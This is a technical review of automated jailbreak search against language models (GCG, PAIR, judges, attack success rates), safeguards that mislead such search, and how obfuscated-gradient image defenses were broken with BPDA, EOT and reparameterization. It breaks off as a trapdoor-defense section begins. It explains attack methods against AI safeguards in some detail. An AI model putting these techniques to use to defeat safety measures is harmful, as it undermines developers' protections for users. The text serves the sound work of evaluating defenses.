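# Language-model safeguards that mislead attack search, and what obfuscated-gradient defenses teach about testing them

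## How attack search works and what can mislead it

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many add safeguards such as input and output filters. They and outside researchers test these safeguards by attacking them. People write some attacks by hand and find many others through attack search, which is any procedure that repeatedly changes an input and uses feedback to find one that makes a model misbehave.

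An attack search needs feedback to do better than guessing, so a defender who cannot remove every input that causes misbehavior can instead spoil the feedback. Some defenses for image classifiers did this in the 2010s through obfuscated gradients, sometimes unintentionally, and attackers later broke them. Some recent language-model safeguards mislead attack search on purpose.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

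An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial example as an image that is close to an ordinary image by some measure of distance but gets the wrong label. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical limit is 0.031, or about 8 steps on a scale of 256, which is too small a change for a person to see.

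Attackers find such images with the same mathematics that developers use to train models. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a chosen answer. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to make the loss small, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. It gives these rates only at the current image, not at images further away.

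The simplest attack of this kind takes one step along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, write its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^t), y)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the true label and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back whenever a step carries it outside the permitted distance. PGD usually finds much stronger attacks than the single step does. Neither method comes with a guarantee, because the loss surface has many separate peaks and a search that climbs from one starting point can end on a low one.

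### Token search: GCG

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) define jailbreaking as a search problem: given a harmful goal $G$, find any prompt $P$ such that $\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \mathrm{True}$. The judge is a model or rule that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack.

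Attack search is harder against a language model than against an image classifier. The judge's verdict is yes or no, so it gives the search no slope to follow. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the search can't move from one token to another in small steps. There are also too many possible sequences to try them all. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *TrapSuffix* that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 allow over $10^{100}$ sequences.

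Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, deals with both difficulties. It leaves the harmful request as it is and searches for a suffix to append. In place of the yes-or-no verdict it uses a loss, the negative log-likelihood of a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request:

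$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right)$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt with its suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. A loss near zero means that the model is almost certain to begin its answer that way. The attack relies on the expectation that a model that has started to comply will continue. The target restates the request because, if it were only the first word, a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless would also lower the loss by getting the model to say "Sure".

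Each GCG step then has four parts.

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at every position of the suffix, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient passes back through that conversion. Each entry estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position.
2. For each position it keeps a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the most promising entries.
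3. It builds a batch of candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current suffix in one token, at a random position, with a replacement drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on every candidate, computes the actual loss and keeps the suffix with the lowest.

Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes, shortlists of 256, batches of 512 and 500 steps, which comes to 256,000 evaluations.

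GCG uses the gradient only to propose candidates. This relies on an assumption stated in *ADAPT* (2026), that a gradient entry predicts the effect of swapping in the corresponding token. The assumption is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. That is why GCG has to check each candidate, as *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains. The method in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with an estimate from a separately trained predictor and leaves the loss and the checking of candidates unchanged.

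The loss is only a proxy for a jailbreak. When Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix against several open models at once, the loss dropped steeply and then flattened. The suffix's success on other models rose and then declined while the optimization was still running. The researchers read the decline as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the models it was optimized on.

### Search without gradients: PAIR and its kin

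GCG needs the model's weights, which most companies keep private for their commercial models. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which only needs to send prompts and read replies. A second language model, the attacker model, writes a candidate prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the exchange 1 for a jailbreak or 0 otherwise. If the score is 1, the loop returns the prompt and stops. Otherwise, it adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker model's conversation history, and the attacker model writes a revised prompt. PAIR runs 30 such conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so it sends no more than 90 queries per request.

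Related attacks vary parts of this loop. TAP, as described in *Graph of Attacks* (2025), produces several candidates per round and checks whether each is relevant to the goal. Some versions of PAIR use a judge that gives a graded score. The version in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) repeats the loop until the score reaches 10 or the rounds run out.

Grades help because a yes-or-no result gives a search no way to measure progress. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a binary score reduces the problem to something close to random search. Their own search used written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer along several dimensions, then uses the result to decide whether to refine a prompt, switch strategy or return to an earlier best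 attempt. With only 10 queries to the target per request, it succeeded on an average of 89.8% of requests across ten open-model settings, as measured by HarmBench.

These loops depend on the judge, and judges make mistakes. Chao and colleagues, who developed PAIR, compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 16% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, wrongly accepted 7% but missed 47%. They chose Llama Guard anyway because they considered it worse to count harmless behavior as a jailbreak than to overlook a real one. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 pairs, including harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones. A rule that matches set phrases accepted 64.2% of the cases it should have rejected. Llama-3-70B, which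 agreed best with the humans, still accepted 11.6%, even though nobody had written those responses to fool it.

### Four signals a defense can corrupt

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a repeated cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the search. GCG uses the gradient to propose candidates and the loss to score them, while PAIR uses an attacker model and a judge. Both also need a rule for when to stop. A defender can therefore corrupt the gradient, the shape of the loss, the judge's score or the stopping rule.

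Obfuscated gradients make the gradient unhelpful to an attack, but the loss itself remains informative. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, PGD has no useful gradient to follow because rounding has no useful derivative, although changing the image still changes the output. A search can still make progress by comparing outputs directly or by getting a usable gradient from another source. GCG is partly protected because it measures each candidate's loss. With a useless gradient, its shortlists would be no better than random draws, but it would still find and keep real improvements, though more slowly.

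A defender can change the shape of the loss by planting decoy minima, which are points where the attacker's loss is low but the attack fails. Even accurate gradients can lead a search to a decoy, and a search that uses only loss values can end up there too. Decoys work because the loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. The trapdoor defense plants them in image classifiers, and TrapSuffix, a fine-tuning method by Du and colleagues, plants them in language models.

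The same gap can mislead a search even without a decoy. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a defense called StruQ, their automated attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, but the higher score gave no information about the defense. An attacker who suspects a decoy needs a different loss or a check on the final output, because a better gradient of the same loss will not help.

Misdirection responses are harmless answers written so that the attacker's judge will score them as successful jailbreaks. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) writes this judge as $S_j$ and the true standard, which the attacker cannot consult, as $S_g$. The defender looks for responses $r$ with $S_j(r) = 1$ and $S_g(r) = 0$.

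Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, argue that an ordinary refusal helps the attacker because refusals follow predictable patterns, which let a judge reliably recognize failed attacks. A misdirection response replaces that signal with a false success. They note that the method depends on success being a matter of judgment. If an attacker can check the outcome directly and easily, for instance by trying a stolen key, a convincing fake does little to help the defender.

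A false success can also end the search early. PAIR stops a run at the first response its judge accepts, so one false success can leave the attacker with a prompt that does not work and queries still unused. Other loops continue after a success. In the general attack that Soosahabi and Namsani model, the loop collects every candidate above a score threshold, the attacker verifies a limited number of them, and the collection shapes the next cycle of prompts. False successes then use up the checks and steer later cycles toward prompts that do not work.

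Gradient searches can stop early too. PGD may stop when successive images barely differ, which also happens on a flat stretch of the loss surface far from any adversarial example. GCG with a fixed number of steps has no success check that could end it early, but it can use all of its steps searching the wrong region.

### What the attacker knows and can do

A security claim needs a threat model, a statement of which attacker the defense is supposed to withstand. Mucsányi and colleagues break the threat model into the attacker's goal, permitted changes and knowledge. For images, the changes must often stay within a small distance of the original, while jailbreaks can usually use any text.

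A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues split the black-box case by whether those outputs include token probabilities or just the generated text. A broken gradient hinders only attackers who use gradients, but a decoy minimum can also mislead those who search on token probabilities. A misdirection response can mislead any attacker who relies on an automatic judge, whatever their access.

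In a transfer attack, the attacker takes an attack found on one model and uses it on another. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Transfer matters for safeguards that mislead search because the search gets its feedback from a model the defender does not control. But nobody has tuned the attack to the defense, and as Chao and colleagues point out in JailbreakBench, transfer from undefended models gives only a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve.

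An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense under test and tuned against it. An attacker can know the defense without having white-box access, for example by knowing that a service returns fake successes but not seeing the model's weights. Security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, a convention that Nasr and colleagues trace to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs.

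### What a low attack success rate can support

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. The ASR depends on what counts as success and how many tries each request gets. Zou and colleagues required the model to output an exact harmful string in one experiment, but accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request in another. On GPT-3.5, their best single short suffix had an ASR of 47.4%, while trying several suffixes gave 86.6%.

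The measured attack success rate also depends on the number of turns scored. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests language-model agents against attackers that react to earlier answers. Scoring only the attacker's first turn gives a success rate of 0–1%, and counting later turns can raise that rate but not lower it.

ASRs from different papers can therefore be very hard to compare. Zou and colleagues report 56% for GCG on the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a suffix optimized separately for each request. Chao and colleagues, in the PAIR paper, report 2% for GCG on the same model with the same number of steps and batch size. The two papers used different requests and different standards of success, and the PAIR paper used the judge that had missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks. The two figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

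Even if everyone agrees on the measure, an ASR near zero could support either of two claims. The stronger claim is that no successful input exists within the threat model, meaning that the judge's verdict on $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is negative for every permitted prompt $P$. The weaker claim is that this search did not find one with this budget.

Zou and colleagues ran four searches against Llama-2-7B-Chat, each for 500 steps with 20 adjustable tokens, and counted a success only when the model produced an exact harmful string. GBDA and PEZ scored 0%, AutoPrompt scored 3%, and GCG scored 57%. A tester who had only the first three would have thought the model close to secure.

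A failed GCG search is also weak evidence that no working suffix exists. The 56% success rate came from a separate search for each request. The same researchers optimized a single suffix over 25 requests together, and it worked on 84% of 100 other requests. Unless those 100 requests were much easier, the separate searches missed many working suffixes.

Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which one working attack is enough to break a defense, but the defender must show that no attack can succeed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They attacked 12 published defenses and achieved a success rate above 90% against most of them, although the majority of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

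If a strong search fails against an ordinary defense, that is at least some evidence that successful inputs are rare or hard to reach. A safeguard that corrupts the feedback that guides the search can make it fail even when such inputs are common, so the failure is much weaker evidence about how many there are.

A defender can claim that harmful inputs are hard to find without claiming that none exist. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that prompts which bypass a model's training exist in theory, but argue that the attack success rate has a ceiling when the attacker can verify only a few candidates. Such a claim is reasonable if an attack takes a lot of computation and the defender states how much. Nasr and colleagues set a demanding bar: they would not credit a defense with security based on computational difficulty if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. Soosahabi and Namsani's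 ceiling also depends on the error rates of the attacker's judge and the number of candidates the attacker can check, and an adaptive attacker will try to change both.

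## How image-classifier defenses hid their gradients and were broken

In the mid-2010s, researchers found that a defense could stop a particular attack without making the classifier harder to fool. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave the name "gradient masking" to defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. It gives an attacker no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples that fool a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

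Papernot and colleagues got around gradient masking with a substitute model. The attacker sends images to the target, records the labels it returns and trains a separate model to imitate it. The substitute has ordinary gradients, so the attacker uses them to find adversarial examples, then tries those on the target. The researchers tested this on handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With substitutes trained on 800 queries, the classifier on Amazon mislabeled 96.19% of the altered images and the one on Google mislabeled 88.94%.

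### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot had helped to propose, was one of the most successful defenses of the time. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Z, T)_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the labels. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same size and at the same temperature to reproduce the first network's probabilities. The second network classifies images at temperature 1.

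Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why attacks failed on these networks. Training divides the logits by a temperature $T$, so the network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. When the temperature is then set to 1, the logits stay large. With $T = 100$, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. Softmax then gives one label a probability of almost exactly 1, and its gradient becomes so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

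The standard attack of the time, which changes a few pixels to make the network output a chosen wrong label, succeeded on only 0.45% of digits against a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Their version succeeded on 96.4% of digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an undistilled network, though they note that this comparison is not entirely fair because they tuned the attack for distilled networks.

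The same two researchers also tested the claim that a higher temperature gives more protection, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In the original experiments on digits, attack success had fallen from 91% at $T = 1$ to 0.5% at $T = 100$. With a stronger attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network. Dividing the logits by $T$ repaired some older attacks, but the single-step gradient attack still failed, and they could not explain why.

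A network can also learn to mask its gradients without being designed to. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, and developers sometimes generate them with a single-step attack, which takes little compute. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed that a network can do well in this training without becoming robust, by bending the loss surface near each image so that the single step goes in a poor direction. On one large image classifier, the similarity between the changes chosen by single-step and multi-step attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after such training. The gradient was still present, and larger on average than in the standard network, but it misled the attack. A single-step attack computed on the trained network itself caused errors on 26.6% of images, while examples transferred from an undefended network caused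 errors on 36.3%.

### Three types of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that is built into a defense rather than learned by a network, and they describe three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because a defense includes an operation with no useful derivative or a numerically unstable calculation. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the color value usually leaves the row unchanged, unless it is large enough to flip an entry.

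Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. One defense resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position and filled the space around it with zeros to reach 331 pixels before classifying it. The gradient differs from run to run, and a change to the image that fools the classifier at one size and position may fail at another.

Exploding and vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to replace the input with a more probable image nearby, which takes many successive evaluations of a network. An attacker who differentiates through all of them must multiply a long series of derivatives, and the product tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system partly for this reason.

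### Three ways to recover a useful gradient

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the forward pass through the real defense, but on the backward pass it replaces the component that hides the gradient with a similar smooth function.

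The simplest case is a defense that cleans up an image with some function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$. Since the cleaned image should look like the original, $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In other words, the attacker runs the image through $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result and applies it to the original image.

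A classifier whose input is a single pixel illustrates this. Suppose the pixel's value is $x = 0.52$, the attacker may change it by at most 0.05, and the defense rounds the result to the nearest tenth, $u$. The attacker's loss is $L = u - 0.58$, and the classifier gives the wrong label when $L$ is above zero. Before the attack, $u = 0.5$ and $L = -0.08$.

The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{dL}{du}\cdot\frac{du}{dx} = 1 \times 0 = 0$$

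because rounding is flat everywhere except at its jumps, where it has no derivative. PGD therefore has no direction to move in and stays at 0.52.

Treating rounding as the identity on the backward pass sets $du/dx$ to 1, so the estimated gradient is 1 and the attack raises the pixel. With a step size of 0.02, the first step raises the pixel to 0.54. That still rounds to 0.5, so the loss does not change, but the estimated gradient is still positive. The attack therefore raises the pixel again, to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The loss is now 0.02, and the classifier gives the wrong label after a total pixel change of 0.04.

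The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. An attacker who ignored the rounding would expect the label to change only above 0.58, which is 0.06 away, and would wrongly conclude that no adversarial example existed within the limit. Athalye and colleagues similarly found that, against real defenses, using the approximation on both passes either failed completely or worked far less well.

Other components need other approximations. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp. BPDA's estimated gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

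Rounding can also mask gradients when it isn't meant as a defense. Developers often store a network's values at low precision so that it can run on small devices. The survey *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that this makes models appear resistant to simple gradient attacks. An attacker can get around the masking by finding adversarial examples on a full-precision copy of the model and using them against the low-precision one.

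Random defenses call for expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, the attacker looks for a change that works on average over many draws of $t$. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample gives a good estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

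The attacker computes this average at every step. For stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, ten samples per step were enough. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA against defenses that are both random and non-differentiable, such as one that rebuilds an image from patches of clean images.

Reparameterization lets an attacker avoid differentiating through a long computation. Suppose $g$ runs an optimization loop that turns any input into a cleaned image before the classifier $f$ sees it. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker can then search over $z$ instead of over pixels, using only the gradient of $f(h(z))$.

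Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN. This defense has a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. For each input, it searches for the $z$ whose image is closest and classifies that image instead. The attack looks directly for a generated image that is close to the original $x$ and gets the wrong label:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

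The term $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong label, and $c$ sets the weight of that term relative to closeness to the original image. The search found an adversarial example for every image, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 on an undefended classifier. These examples would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, which would leave them unchanged, but the real one resisted them because its search for the closest image is imperfect and shifts them slightly. The researchers then went back to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images.

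### The ICLR 2018 case study

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly, while staying within the limits on image changes that each paper had set.

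The table gives accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Defense | Images | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
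| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The original evaluations often left out attacks that were harder to carry out. Random resizing was tested against attacks on a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and its paper called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) samples from the full range, so it doesn't have to include every combination. It reduced accuracy to zero even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Stochastic activation pruning was tested against only a single gradient step, calculated from one random draw. EOT also reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

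Two of the nine papers did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training. The stronger one trained on examples from a multi-step attack, solving

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\right]$$

The inner maximization seeks the worst change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that alters no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. PGD approximates this change at each training step. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the network $F$ so that the worst change does little damage.

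On CIFAR-10, the network kept 47% accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its developers had claimed. Gradient attacks worked normally and succeeded on some images, as expected against a partly robust classifier. However, training against changes measured by the largest pixel difference gives little protection against changes measured in other ways, and researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet.

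Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had seemed to raise this 47% to 80%. The real figure was 30%, so the encoding had made adversarial training worse. Its developers had trained the network on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to resist strong attacks. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network brought no benefit.

### Five warning signs

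Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a search has failed on a classifier that is still vulnerable.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack has more chances to improve, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also use gradients. If using them gives a worse result, the gradients are misleading.
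3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. With no limit on the change, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a successful input certainly exists.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. If 100,000 random points within the limit include one, a working gradient search should have found one too.
5. A larger limit on the change does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed, and the attacker has many new ones to choose from.

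The second sign had appeared in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, gives a later example. An attack that can set pixels to any value should bring an image classifier's accuracy to zero, but one iterative attack left it at 16%. On another version of the classifier, only the single-step attack reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers concluded that the usual loss was masking the gradients and worked on improving the attack.

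### Passing the checklist proves little

The five signs can show that an evaluation went wrong, but many researchers began to argue that a defense with none of them must be sound. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defense that it missed.

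Parametric noise injection adds random noise to values inside a network:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha_i \cdot \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $v_i$ is a weight or an intermediate value, $\eta$ is the noise and $\alpha_i$ is a strength that the network learns during adversarial training. The defense had passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues trained the same networks with and without the noise, then attacked them with ordinary PGD and with PGD using EOT.

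On a ResNet-50 image classifier with a limit of 2/255 per pixel, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 65.44% without noise and 70.26% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%. With a limit of 4/255, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with it, and the noisy network fell to 44.50% under EOT. All 16 noisy networks, across two architectures, did worse under PGD with EOT than the network without noise, though some kept a small advantage against the weaker single-step attack.

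Their results also suggest why the checklist missed the problem. The noise made both single-step and iterative attacks too weak, but the iterative attack was still the stronger of the two, as expected. With the 2/255 limit, the noisy ResNet-50 kept 70.26% accuracy under the iterative attack and 77.60% under the single-step attack.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist but warn that even this may not catch every case. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a problem that remained after the randomness was removed. A plot of the defense's loss near an image was full of spikes and local minima. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum. Two existing tests for gradient masking, one of them this kind of plot, would have shown that the original evaluation was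 unreliable.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes the tests for gradient masking because they mostly give a yes-or-no answer, even though masking can be slight or severe. It proposes several measures of how much a network masks its gradients.

Recent papers still use checklists to test for obfuscated gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks three properties drawn from Athalye and colleagues' guidelines to argue that its defense does not obfuscate gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026) finds that white-box attacks strongly affect an object detector while transfer attacks have almost no effect. It counts this as evidence against obfuscation but leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work. These checks are worth running, but parametric noise injection passed similar ones.

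### Thirteen adaptive evaluations that fell short

By 2020 most researchers accepted that they needed to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, and about a third had in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation. Using only well-known techniques, they showed that every defense was substantially less robust than claimed and that most added no robustness.

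Some defenders reused an attack built for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. Its developers used BPDA to handle the non-differentiable reconstruction, but they repeated the whole attack several times instead of averaging over the random deletions at each step. With BPDA alone, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 35%. Adding EOT, which averaged over 40 samples per step, lowered it to 15%. An adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone.

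Mixup inference, which blends the input with other randomly chosen images, had a similar problem. Its developers ran several attacks and averaged the changes they produced, but this helped little because each attack had followed a noisy gradient and failed. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack and reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the network without the defense. The original results had already suggested that the developers' adaptive attack was weak, since for one network it did about as well as an attack that ignored the defense.

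One of the thirteen defenses, the k-winners-take-all network, was designed to destroy its own gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many values on or off and make the output jump. Its designers assumed that if gradient attacks failed, black-box attacks would fail too, and the only black-box attacks they tested were transferred from other models. But transfer attacks often fail even against undefended models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defense by estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy under attack fell from 13.1% to 0% for the standard network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

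Other searches had stopped too soon. The original evaluation of a defense that trains several diverse networks together used 10 attack steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three attempts per image. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to 0%. The original evaluation had included many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD, and when one failed the others tended to fail too.

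The defense based on error-correcting codes combines the votes of many small classifiers. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attack could change every pixel by up to 0.5. A change that large can turn any image into the same plain gray, so accuracy that high was a sign that the attack was failing. The developers instead took the decline in accuracy as evidence that their defense did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials in the code. They removed it, changed the loss and restarted the attack several times, which reduced accuracy at the ordinary limit of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

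Several evaluations used a loss that did not measure what the attacker needed, which better gradients could not fix. In one defense, a classifier picks a label, and a separate detector for that label then decides whether to reject the image. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels. Only the detector for the label the classifier picks affects the result, so the attack could raise the score of an irrelevant one. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target label in advance, raised the score of its detector and repeated this for every wrong label. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

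A loss is called consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can end at a point where the attack fails, such as one of the decoys that the trapdoor defense plants.

An attacker also has to judge when it is reasonable to stop. Tramèr and colleagues had no proof that 11% was the defense's true accuracy under attack. They believed it was close because both the defense and their attack were simple, the defense showed no sign of masking, and doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

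Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise keeping attacks simple, because each added component can introduce errors. One defense's developers had combined four goals in a single loss, two of which needed BPDA to produce any gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an ordinary adversarial example and moved it gradually back toward the original image until the detector accepted it. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the attacks. They warn that BPDA works only on functions that are already nearly differentiable, so it cannot make an arbitrary loss usable.

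They also advise against turning their thirteen attacks into a standard test. They argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but still isn't robust. AutoAttack, an automated set of strong attacks, had been run on four of the same defenses. On two of them, it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely.

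## Decoy minima planted in classifiers: the trapdoor defense and its break

Obfuscated gradients keep an attack search from finding adversarial examples. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, instead trained image classifiers to have extra adversarial examples that are easy to find. They called these weaknesses trapdoors, and each one is a decoy minimum. A search that ends at one fools the classifier, but the resulting image resembles a pattern the defender knows, so a separate detector can reject it.

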